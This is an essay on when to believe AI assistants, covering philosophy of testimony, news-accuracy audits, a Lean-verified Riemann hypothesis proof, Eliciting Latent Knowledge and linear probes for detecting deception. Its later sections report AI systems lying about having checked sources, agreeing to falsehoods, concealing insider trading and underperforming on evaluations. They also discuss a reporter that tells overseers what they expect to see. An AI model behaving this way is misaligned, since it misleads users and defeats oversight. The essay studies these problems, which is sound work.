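Richard Moran thinks both sides leave out what is special about being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. An assurance counts as a reason only because the speaker intends it as one, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in a room whether or not they meant to leave it.

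Lackey replies with the example of an eavesdropper. Suppose a colleague of the insurer secretly listens to the call, knows just as much about the witness, and judges people equally well. The witness has given the colleague no assurance, but the colleague seems to have no reason to be less confident that it was freezing. The objection succeeds as a point about how much to believe, but an assurance also affects who can complain. If the statement is false, the insurer, unlike the colleague, can say to the witness, "You told me it was freezing."

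### A teacher who does not believe what she teaches

An assistant may be unable to give an assurance, and it may have no beliefs. Many philosophers have held that a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge, and on most accounts knowledge requires belief. These philosophers compare testimony with memory, since a person can't remember a fact they never knew.

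Lackey's best-known case against this view involves Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She nevertheless teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they can come to know this even though Stella doesn't know it herself.

Stella fails one of the tests for witnesses described earlier, because she doesn't believe what she says. Her statement to the class is still good evidence, because she repeats textbooks based on biologists' findings and would have said something different if the textbooks had been different.

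A defender of the older view could reply that the pupils get their knowledge from the biologists, who do believe in evolution, and that Stella only passes it on. The same reply would apply to an assistant that repeats a meteorologist's report. It works less well when an assistant combines several documents into a new conclusion, because nobody already believed that conclusion.

Stella's case supports only a limited conclusion about assistants. A statement can be useful even if the speaker doesn't believe it, but something else has to keep it accurate. For Stella, that is the textbook. If a pupil asks a question the textbook doesn't cover, she may answer from her own beliefs, and the class couldn't tell. An assistant with a weather record is in a similar position to Stella with her textbook, and it may be much less reliable without a record.

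### Four accounts of an assistant's answer

The simplest account treats the assistant as an instrument, like a thermometer. Its sincerity doesn't matter, only how often it is right under the present conditions. This account avoids disputes about machine minds and gives the insurer something to measure. Magnus objects that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, because it varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and can change whenever the company updates the system. But ordinary instruments also work only within a limited range. A user who knows how often an assistant is right about Norwegian weather before its cutoff has a useful figure, even if it doesn't apply to other questions.

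A larger difficulty is that people can talk to an assistant. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, compare beliefs formed from a chatbot with beliefs formed by reading a thermometer, but note that chatbot users can ask follow-up questions and challenge a mistaken premise. This gives the insurer more ways to investigate. It also creates a source of error that thermometers don't have, because a user's hopes can influence the assistant's answer.

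Another account treats the answer as a new kind of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust rather than mere reliance. Freiman accepts that machines fail all three tests, and proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", with three conditions of its own:

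- The output states a claim, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generates the claim and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree.

This account is attractive mainly because the insurer responds to the assistant's answer as a sentence with a meaning, whereas a column of mercury has to be interpreted. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that no human is speaking can keep the same reasons for believing the announcement. Freiman's concept covers beliefs of this sort without implying that the machine has a mind. Recorded announcements themselves don't qualify, because no AI generates them. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also accepts testimony from AI, but argues that an intermediate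 category is unnecessary.

However, it isn't always clear what counts as AI-testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor realises that an AI wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because a human chose the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony. Bell also objects, more generally, that a new name doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the output. The insurer would still have to work that out separately.

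*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that chatbots' output is literally meaningless. On widely held theories, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows conventions that they could have broken, or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to. According to Mallory, chatbots meet none of these conditions. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

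Mallory's solution is that users treat the output as the words of a fictional speaker, much as an audience treats a banana as Brutus's dagger. People can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns roughly where the town is, without thinking that Italy is a boot. Mallory also uses this account to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. The secretary had watched him write the program, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that such users were deluded, but Mallory finds it more plausible that the secretary was knowingly playing along.

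The argument about causal connections may be the weakest of the three. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that thinking about a substance such as water requires conditions outside the thinker's head, which might include causal contact with water or learning the idea from others. A model has never touched ice, but it has learned from a lot of text by people who have. Mallory acknowledges that philosophers seldom explain why this connection isn't enough.

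Even if Mallory is right about meaning, the fiction is useful only when something real controls its content. Picturing Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone because the coastline really has that shape. Similarly, imagining a speaker behind the assistant's words helps people learn about the weather in Oslo only if accurate weather records influenced those words. Mallory deliberately leaves the question of how much to believe to other theories, so the insurer still has to consider how reliable the assistant is.

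Bell would let the insurer keep thinking of the assistant as if it were a human witness, but only as a model, the way engineers study a small bridge to learn about a large one. The approach adapts Mary Hesse's theory of analogies in science. A conclusion about human witnesses carries over to an AI system if the two share certain observable features, the conclusion about humans rests on those features, and no known difference between the two would undermine it.

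Someone choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. AI systems have counterparts to all three, so a user can check the same things. Bell pairs human ignorance with gaps in training data, and a speaker's competence in a subject with the reliability of a system's outputs on that subject. Bell lists no counterpart to sincerity, so the insurer shouldn't infer anything from an assistant's frank tone.

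The analogy between human experts and AI systems sometimes needs correcting. Laypeople may defer to an expert whose reasoning they haven't worked through themselves. If the same rule applied to AI systems, people could defer to one whenever they hadn't done the task, even if they could check the answer in a few seconds. Bell proposes going back to the human case to look for the missing condition, such as whether the layperson could easily have done the work.

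Bell's approach is the most practical of the four for someone who already knows how to question a witness, because it produces a list of things to check. It suggests that gaps in training data matter in the same way as a witness's ignorance, but the insurer still needs measurements to find those gaps. Bell also accepts that the approach is poorly suited to questions about a model's internal workings, such as how a particular kind of training affects its reliability.

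### Five ways of checking a source

Magnus argues that chatbots defeat the five methods people ordinarily use to decide whether to believe something they read online. The examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, when it couldn't look anything up. Many assistants now search the web and give links, which helps with some of the methods but not others.

One method is to consider the authority of the source. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of how people talk and no independent connection to the things they talk about. Magnus adds that genuine quotation and citation require consulting the sources. An assistant that searches can do this, and the insurer can then judge the page's authority instead of the assistant's. A link to the Norwegian weather service carries more authority than one to a travel blog. But the page supports the answer only if it contains the claim, and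 earlier cases showed that models sometimes ignore the right page, cite fake news or make a cautious statement sound certain.

People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the subject together. Style is not a reliable sign of knowledge in a language model, because training teaches it to write like an expert whether or not the content is right. In March 2023, Heersmink or a co-author asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. Search doesn't make style a more reliable sign of accuracy, and a row of links may even make a wrong answer look more scholarly.

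Plausible content is a better test, but Magnus thinks it works only for rejecting answers. ChatGPT once explained that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" takes its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see from its name that this is wrong. Magnus argues that plausibility isn't a reason to accept an answer, since a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing. That claim about chatbots is too strong for current models, whose confidence partly tracks their accuracy. But "It was below freezing in Oslo" would sound plausible for almost any January morning, so its plausibility is weak evidence about a particular one.

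Another method is to test the source on facts the reader already knows. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. An AI assistant's knowledge can be uneven. Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then get the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis completely wrong. Only a handful of papers use that name. A search might find them and fix this error, but the assistant's answers will still be uneven if it searches for some questions and not others. The test works best when the known facts resemble the unknown one, so an insurer who wants last week's temperature learns little from checking the assistant on winters ten years ago.

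The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus says that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and the links in their answers can show whether that is true in a given case. If two assistants rely on the same page, an insurer who counts both answers uses the same evidence twice, which was the radiologists' mistake.

Magnus also asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. An assistant that searches can save time, because finding the right page often takes much longer than reading it. Magnus's argument therefore remains strong against answers without sources, but when an answer includes links, it is mainly a reason to open them.

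### Whether a model's statements express beliefs

Magnus and Bell both assume that current systems have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, though neither claims to have settled the matter. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having beliefs, and the evidence on whether models meet them is mixed.

Beliefs respond to evidence and affect what a person does. Mallory uses this to distinguish belief from imagination. The secretary could rationally imagine that ELIZA was intelligent while believing that it wasn't, but she couldn't rationally both believe and not believe it. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they think anything with a state that does what a belief does has a belief, whatever it is made of. On this view, a model could have beliefs. Bell notes that Cappelen and Dever are optimistic about present-day systems, and that other philosophers suggest models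 may have states that resemble beliefs only in some respects.

The experiments on pushback are evidence against attributing stable beliefs to at least some models. The small model usually dropped its false answers only in a new conversation, so any beliefs it had seem to have depended more on the conversation than on the model.

A believer may also need some connection to the world. Magnus argues that a chatbot represents only discourse, and considers an apparent counterexample. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model only on records of Othello games. It became fairly good at suggesting legal moves, and the researchers found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training also includes Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else, so any model of the board is only a small part of its model of discourse, and other material can interfere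 with it. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no model of the board, just as knowing about Shakespeare doesn't prevent a person from having one.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion, and concluded that machines can't assert anything. Some models now give answers that differ from their written reasoning in a way that looks relevant. DeepSeek agreed with the user about traffic lights after recognising in its reasoning that this would be a lie, and Gemini 3, a little like Stella, usually gave sensible answers about events that it treated as fiction in its reasoning. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these cases are suggestive at most.

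### Models and Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, since people forget, so the sentence isn't a contradiction. The usual explanation for the absurdity is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half denies that belief.

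Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the paradox to test whether models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. They tested 12 models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open ones, each with reasoning switched on and off. For each of 200 statements, they wrote three sentences and attributed them to a speaker called Robin:

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
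- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They then asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, Moore's kind of sentence less often, and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the sentence made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

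In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet in class and adds, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the ordinary sentence. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting from reading aloud.

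In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether these judgments come from thinking about the speaker. Suppose Robin has seen the engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't shake off the belief that it will give way. What she may properly say depends on the rule for assertion:

| Rule | "It is safe" | "It is not safe" | "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" |
|---|---|---|---|
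| Assert only what you believe | No | Yes | No |
| Assert only what your evidence justifies | Yes | No | Yes |

The second rule, which draws on Lackey's work, allows Stella to teach evolution, but the first does not. The researchers gave each model 12 situations like this and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the belief rule, so they predicted that Robin would say the walkway was unsafe, against her own evidence. When the K2 models used reasoning, their answers fit both rules equally well.

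The researchers also asked the models how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." A consistent model would accept only situations in which it had expected her to say this. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were fully consistent. With reasoning off, the model families accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they should have ruled out, compared with between 27% and 58% with reasoning on.

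Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, rather than working it out from what a speaker would say. Moore's name appears in more than 89% of the reasoning texts from Qwen and Claude, which supports this view. But some of the inconsistency may be harmless. A listener has to explain a very odd sentence somehow, and it is sensible to suppose that the speaker's fears conflict with the evidence. Larger commercial models may also do better.

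All the questions were about Robin, so the results don't show whether a model believes its own statements. They do weaken the argument that a model must have beliefs because it correctly answers questions about how speakers should express them. A model can learn the rules for sentences such as "I believe it was freezing" from text. When an assistant uses those words, the insurer should read them as a hedge and judge it by how often such answers turn out to be right.

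### When the answer is out of date

Suppose that in July the weather service finds a fault in its thermometer and corrects the reading for that January morning to 2°C. In December, an assistant that doesn't search and has training data only up to May tells the insurer that it was below freezing that morning. The insurer would now treat this statement differently depending on which account it followed.

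They disagree first about who is at fault. If the assistant is an instrument, the user may be at fault for relying on it beyond its range, or a company for not stating that range clearly. Sanford Goldberg similarly says that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Freiman describes responsibility as spread over "many hands", which could here include the developer, the company that built the product and whoever switched search off. This is realistic, but Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility, and the insurer could end up with nobody to complain to. On Mallory's account, the fictional speaker can't be at fault, so any blame must again fall on real people.

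Bell's approach better explains what went wrong. A careful human witness who had heard no news since May would have said so, and the assistant should have done the same. But Bell says that AI systems, unlike humans, can't be proper targets of resentment, so the comparison identifies the mistake but not who is to blame for it. Moran's idea of assurance can partly answer that question. The assistant may be unable to vouch for its answer, but a company that advertises up-to-date answers has made a promise about its product, and users can hold the company to it.

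A user who knows about the gap may still be entitled to trust the assistant. A reductionist would say that the assistant's good record up to May is no reason to think it knows about July. A defender of default trust would ask whether the gap is a good enough reason for doubt. On either view, the answer depends on how often facts of this kind change. If weather services later correct one reading in 200, an insurer who would otherwise be 98% confident should drop only to about 97.5%. For the name of the prime minister, a similar gap lowered the figure from 98% to 74%. The insurer can therefore keep trusting the assistant about old temperatures, unless a large claim depends on one, while refusing to trust it about who governs Britain.

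The accounts differ most over the question "How do you know?" A thermometer can't answer, so the insurer has to inspect its records. An encyclopedia may have footnotes. A witness can say, "I scraped ice off my windscreen at seven," which gives the insurer new evidence to compare with what the neighbours remember. On Bell's approach, it is natural to ask an assistant the same question. On the instrument view, the assistant's reply is just another reading, and on Mallory's it may only continue the story.

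In 2023, an American lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the cases were in legal databases, although it had no way to search them. The cases didn't exist, and a judge fined him and another lawyer.

A reply is better evidence that the assistant checked the weather records if the assistant would be unlikely to give it without checking. Suppose that, when asked, an assistant that has checked says so 90% of the time, and one that hasn't makes the same claim 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a user who started at even odds should be 60% confident that it checked. If it instead gives a working link to the right record 90% of the time when it has checked and 3% of the time when it hasn't, the ratio is 30 and the user should be 97% confident. The user can also read the temperature on the linked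 page, and might find the July correction there.

Asking sources for their evidence is useful even when they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who both report that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other that it was Seth alone. A listener who hears only their shared conclusion will think it well supported, even though their evidence conflicts. Similarly, two assistants could both tell the insurer that it was below freezing, one citing the original reading and the other a report from a different morning.

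## Systems that have seen or worked out more than the user

An assistant that reads twenty web pages to answer a question has more information than a user who has read none of them. Unlike the listener who seeded the clouds, this user has no extra fact, but may still be able to check the answer. Checking takes a few minutes if the answer links to a news article, but requires a powerful computer if the answer is a proof millions of lines long. There is no established way to check an answer when people can't tell whether it is right.

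### Answers based on pages the user has not read

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports how well AI assistants answered questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

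The journalists found at least one significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and sourcing in 31%. The two problems affected the assistants very differently:

| Assistant | Significant factual errors | Significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% |

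The factual errors in the table exclude misquotations, which the journalists rated separately. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. With misquotations included, each of the four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers.

The 31% figure for sourcing includes answers with no links as well as answers whose links failed to support their claims. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. The sourcing figure for the other three assistants combined is 18%.

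At least 6% of answers must have had problems with both accuracy and sourcing, since only 45% had any significant problem (20 + 31 − 45). At least 11% had a sourcing problem but no significant inaccuracy (31 − 20). So a user who finds that a link doesn't support a claim has lost a reason to believe it, but hasn't shown that it is false.

Opening the link can reveal several kinds of mistake. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was overturned, but the cited article said the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article supported the claim, so a reader could spot the mistake only from the date. Gemini based part of an answer about Elon Musk on a satirical radio segment.

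Perplexity made a different mistake when a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This conclusion ignored the coverage condition, because the site hadn't covered the story.

The test may have made the sourcing figures worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. It might do this less when users don't ask for a particular source. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o and the Gemini answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates are also out of date. By the time of the test, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

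Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right but still fail on context and judgement. Users can look for such problems by following links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

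On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

The proof has about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. But nobody had to read it to find out whether it was correct, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

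*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, a formal proof that 14 is even must show that 14 equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof supplies the number 7, and the checker confirms that 2 × 7 = 14. If the proof supplied 8, the checker would reject it. The result is the same whether the 7 came from a professor, a child or a lucky guess. A long proof combines a huge number of small steps, each of which can use only the axioms, the rules of logic and results already proved.

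In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Other programs, including AI systems, can propose steps by any method, but the proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

The day after Alpöge's announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library. The communities answered four questions:

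| Question | What they confirmed |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's definition |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

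Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted it too.

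None of this depends on Claude's honesty or confidence. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code that tries to trick the user and recommends the strictest checks for them, so the procedure is meant to work even if the proof's author is trying to cheat. In terms of likelihood ratios, the evidence for the theorem comes from how rarely the checkers accept a bad proof.

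### Checking the statement

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows any "natural number" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because an AI system can then prove the easy one.

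A formal proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. Xena examined 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short enough for an expert to check by reading. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In ordinary notation, it says:

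for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes s = 1.

The definition was also public well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier statement to suit the proof.

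Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reported meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. Someone who relies on such a result still has to trust whoever wrote the definitions.

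### Checking the checker

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers fixed their bug within days, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

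Lawrence Paulson, who works on a different proof assistant, uses this case to criticise reliance on extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares relying on an extra checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

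The value of a second checker depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each of two checkers has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular bad proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. If one copies the other's code, that chance could still be one in 1,000. For example, another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the official code.

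By the time Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, there was a stronger safeguard. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that the set theory used in that proof is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the checking didn't rely only on Claude's work. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and checkers written by other people accepted the proof of the hypothesis.

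Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Users don't have to rely on his observation, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. According to Sutherland, con-leche checked the full proof in under four minutes using 64 threads.

The checks show that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI systems. The 22 November version has 265 pages and still assumes 13 statements that the Lean code proves but the guide doesn't. Mathematicians can therefore use the theorem before they understand its proof. But formal proof isn't available for most questions people ask assistants, such as whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient or whether a company will keep its promises.

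### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a case in which people can't check the answer at all. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after each possible series of actions and chooses actions that lead to a video the owner would like.

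Suppose a thief takes a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. The owner sees the picture and thinks the diamond is safe. An AI system that predicts the camera's video may have had to work out that the diamond would be gone in order to predict the video correctly. This is latent knowledge, meaning information the system has that doesn't appear in its ordinary output.

The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine training a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions using its internal activity. The owner supplies the training data by answering questions about many past cases. This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator answers from the system's own information about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives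 that as its answer.

| What happened | Owner's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the stand is visibly empty | No | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and a picture hides this | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, the reporters give the same answers, so training on those cases favours neither. In the third, the owner's answer is wrong, and the human simulator matches it. If 20 of 1,000 training cases are like this, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 98%, so training would favour the wrong reporter.

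Collecting more human judgments doesn't solve the problem. Both reporters score perfectly if all the judgments are correct, and the human simulator does better if some are wrong. Removing every case in which the owner might be mistaken also removes the cases that could distinguish the two reporters.

Giving the owner more cameras or AI assistance helps because fewer tricks succeed, but a more capable system might find tricks that defeat the new cameras too. Another idea is to favour the simpler reporter, on the grounds that reporting a fact should be simpler than modelling a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that the system might represent the world so differently from how humans think that translating its representation would be harder than predicting what a person would say.

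"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works even in the worst case, so a counterexample to a proposal shows only that it could fail. Ordinary training might produce a direct translator in practice. But the concern applies beyond vaults, because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. When raters are mistaken, training can reward a convincing answer over a true one. Sycophancy is a related problem, but a sycophantic assistant follows one user's beliefs, whereas a human simulator predicts what people would conclude from the evidence they can see.

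Under the guru rule, the listener considers what the source would think if it also had the listener's information. A human simulator instead reports what the listener would think without the source's information, so the owner learns nothing from its answer that they couldn't have concluded from the video.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

If a model's answers may not reveal what it knows, researchers can look at its internal activity instead. When a model processes a statement, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns that list into a probability that the statement is true:

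p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds the results and adds b. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers choose w and b so that the probe does well on statements they have already labelled true or false.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, comes close to the diamond case. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still find the right answer inside the model. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. For example, if AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when Bob appeared, recovering 75% of the difference would raise it to 0.80.

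This is encouraging because people will want to use probes on questions harder than the ones they can label. But the researchers added the errors to models that had already learned the answers. A model that learned from the start to predict human judgments might store its knowledge in a form that is harder to find.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) looked for deception in more realistic situations than earlier work had. It tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, which in some tests concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat answers caused a false alarm, a probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

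Even with these results, the probe would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. This share is low despite the high likelihood ratio of 95, because the starting odds are only 1 to 999. A developer could use such a probe to choose answers for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not establish that a model was lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

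Other tests have been less favourable. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, collected more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detection methods consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation alone didn't show whether the model was lying, which is when a user most needs a detector.

### What a probe may be tracking

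Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a probe can do well on test statements without detecting what a model believes. They found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones often failed when the statements contained "not". A probe that detected belief should work on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

They also examined a method by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels, which makes it attractive when people can't tell what is true. The method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If p⁺ is the probe's output for a statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, the method looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

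(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 50% every time. Burns and colleagues found the method 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

But other properties also fit this pattern. For example, many people falsely believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. A probe that tracks truth, like the direct translator, might give this claim a probability of 5% and its negation 95%, while a probe that tracks what most people would say, like the human simulator, might give the reverse. Both probes score 0.0025, so the method can't distinguish them.

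In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen in practice. They added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, and the method often found a probe that tracked Alice's opinion rather than the right answer.

Researchers have since reduced the problem with negation. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler trained probes on both positive and negated statements, and the probes separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. This answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, but not the concern that the probe might track something merely correlated with truth.

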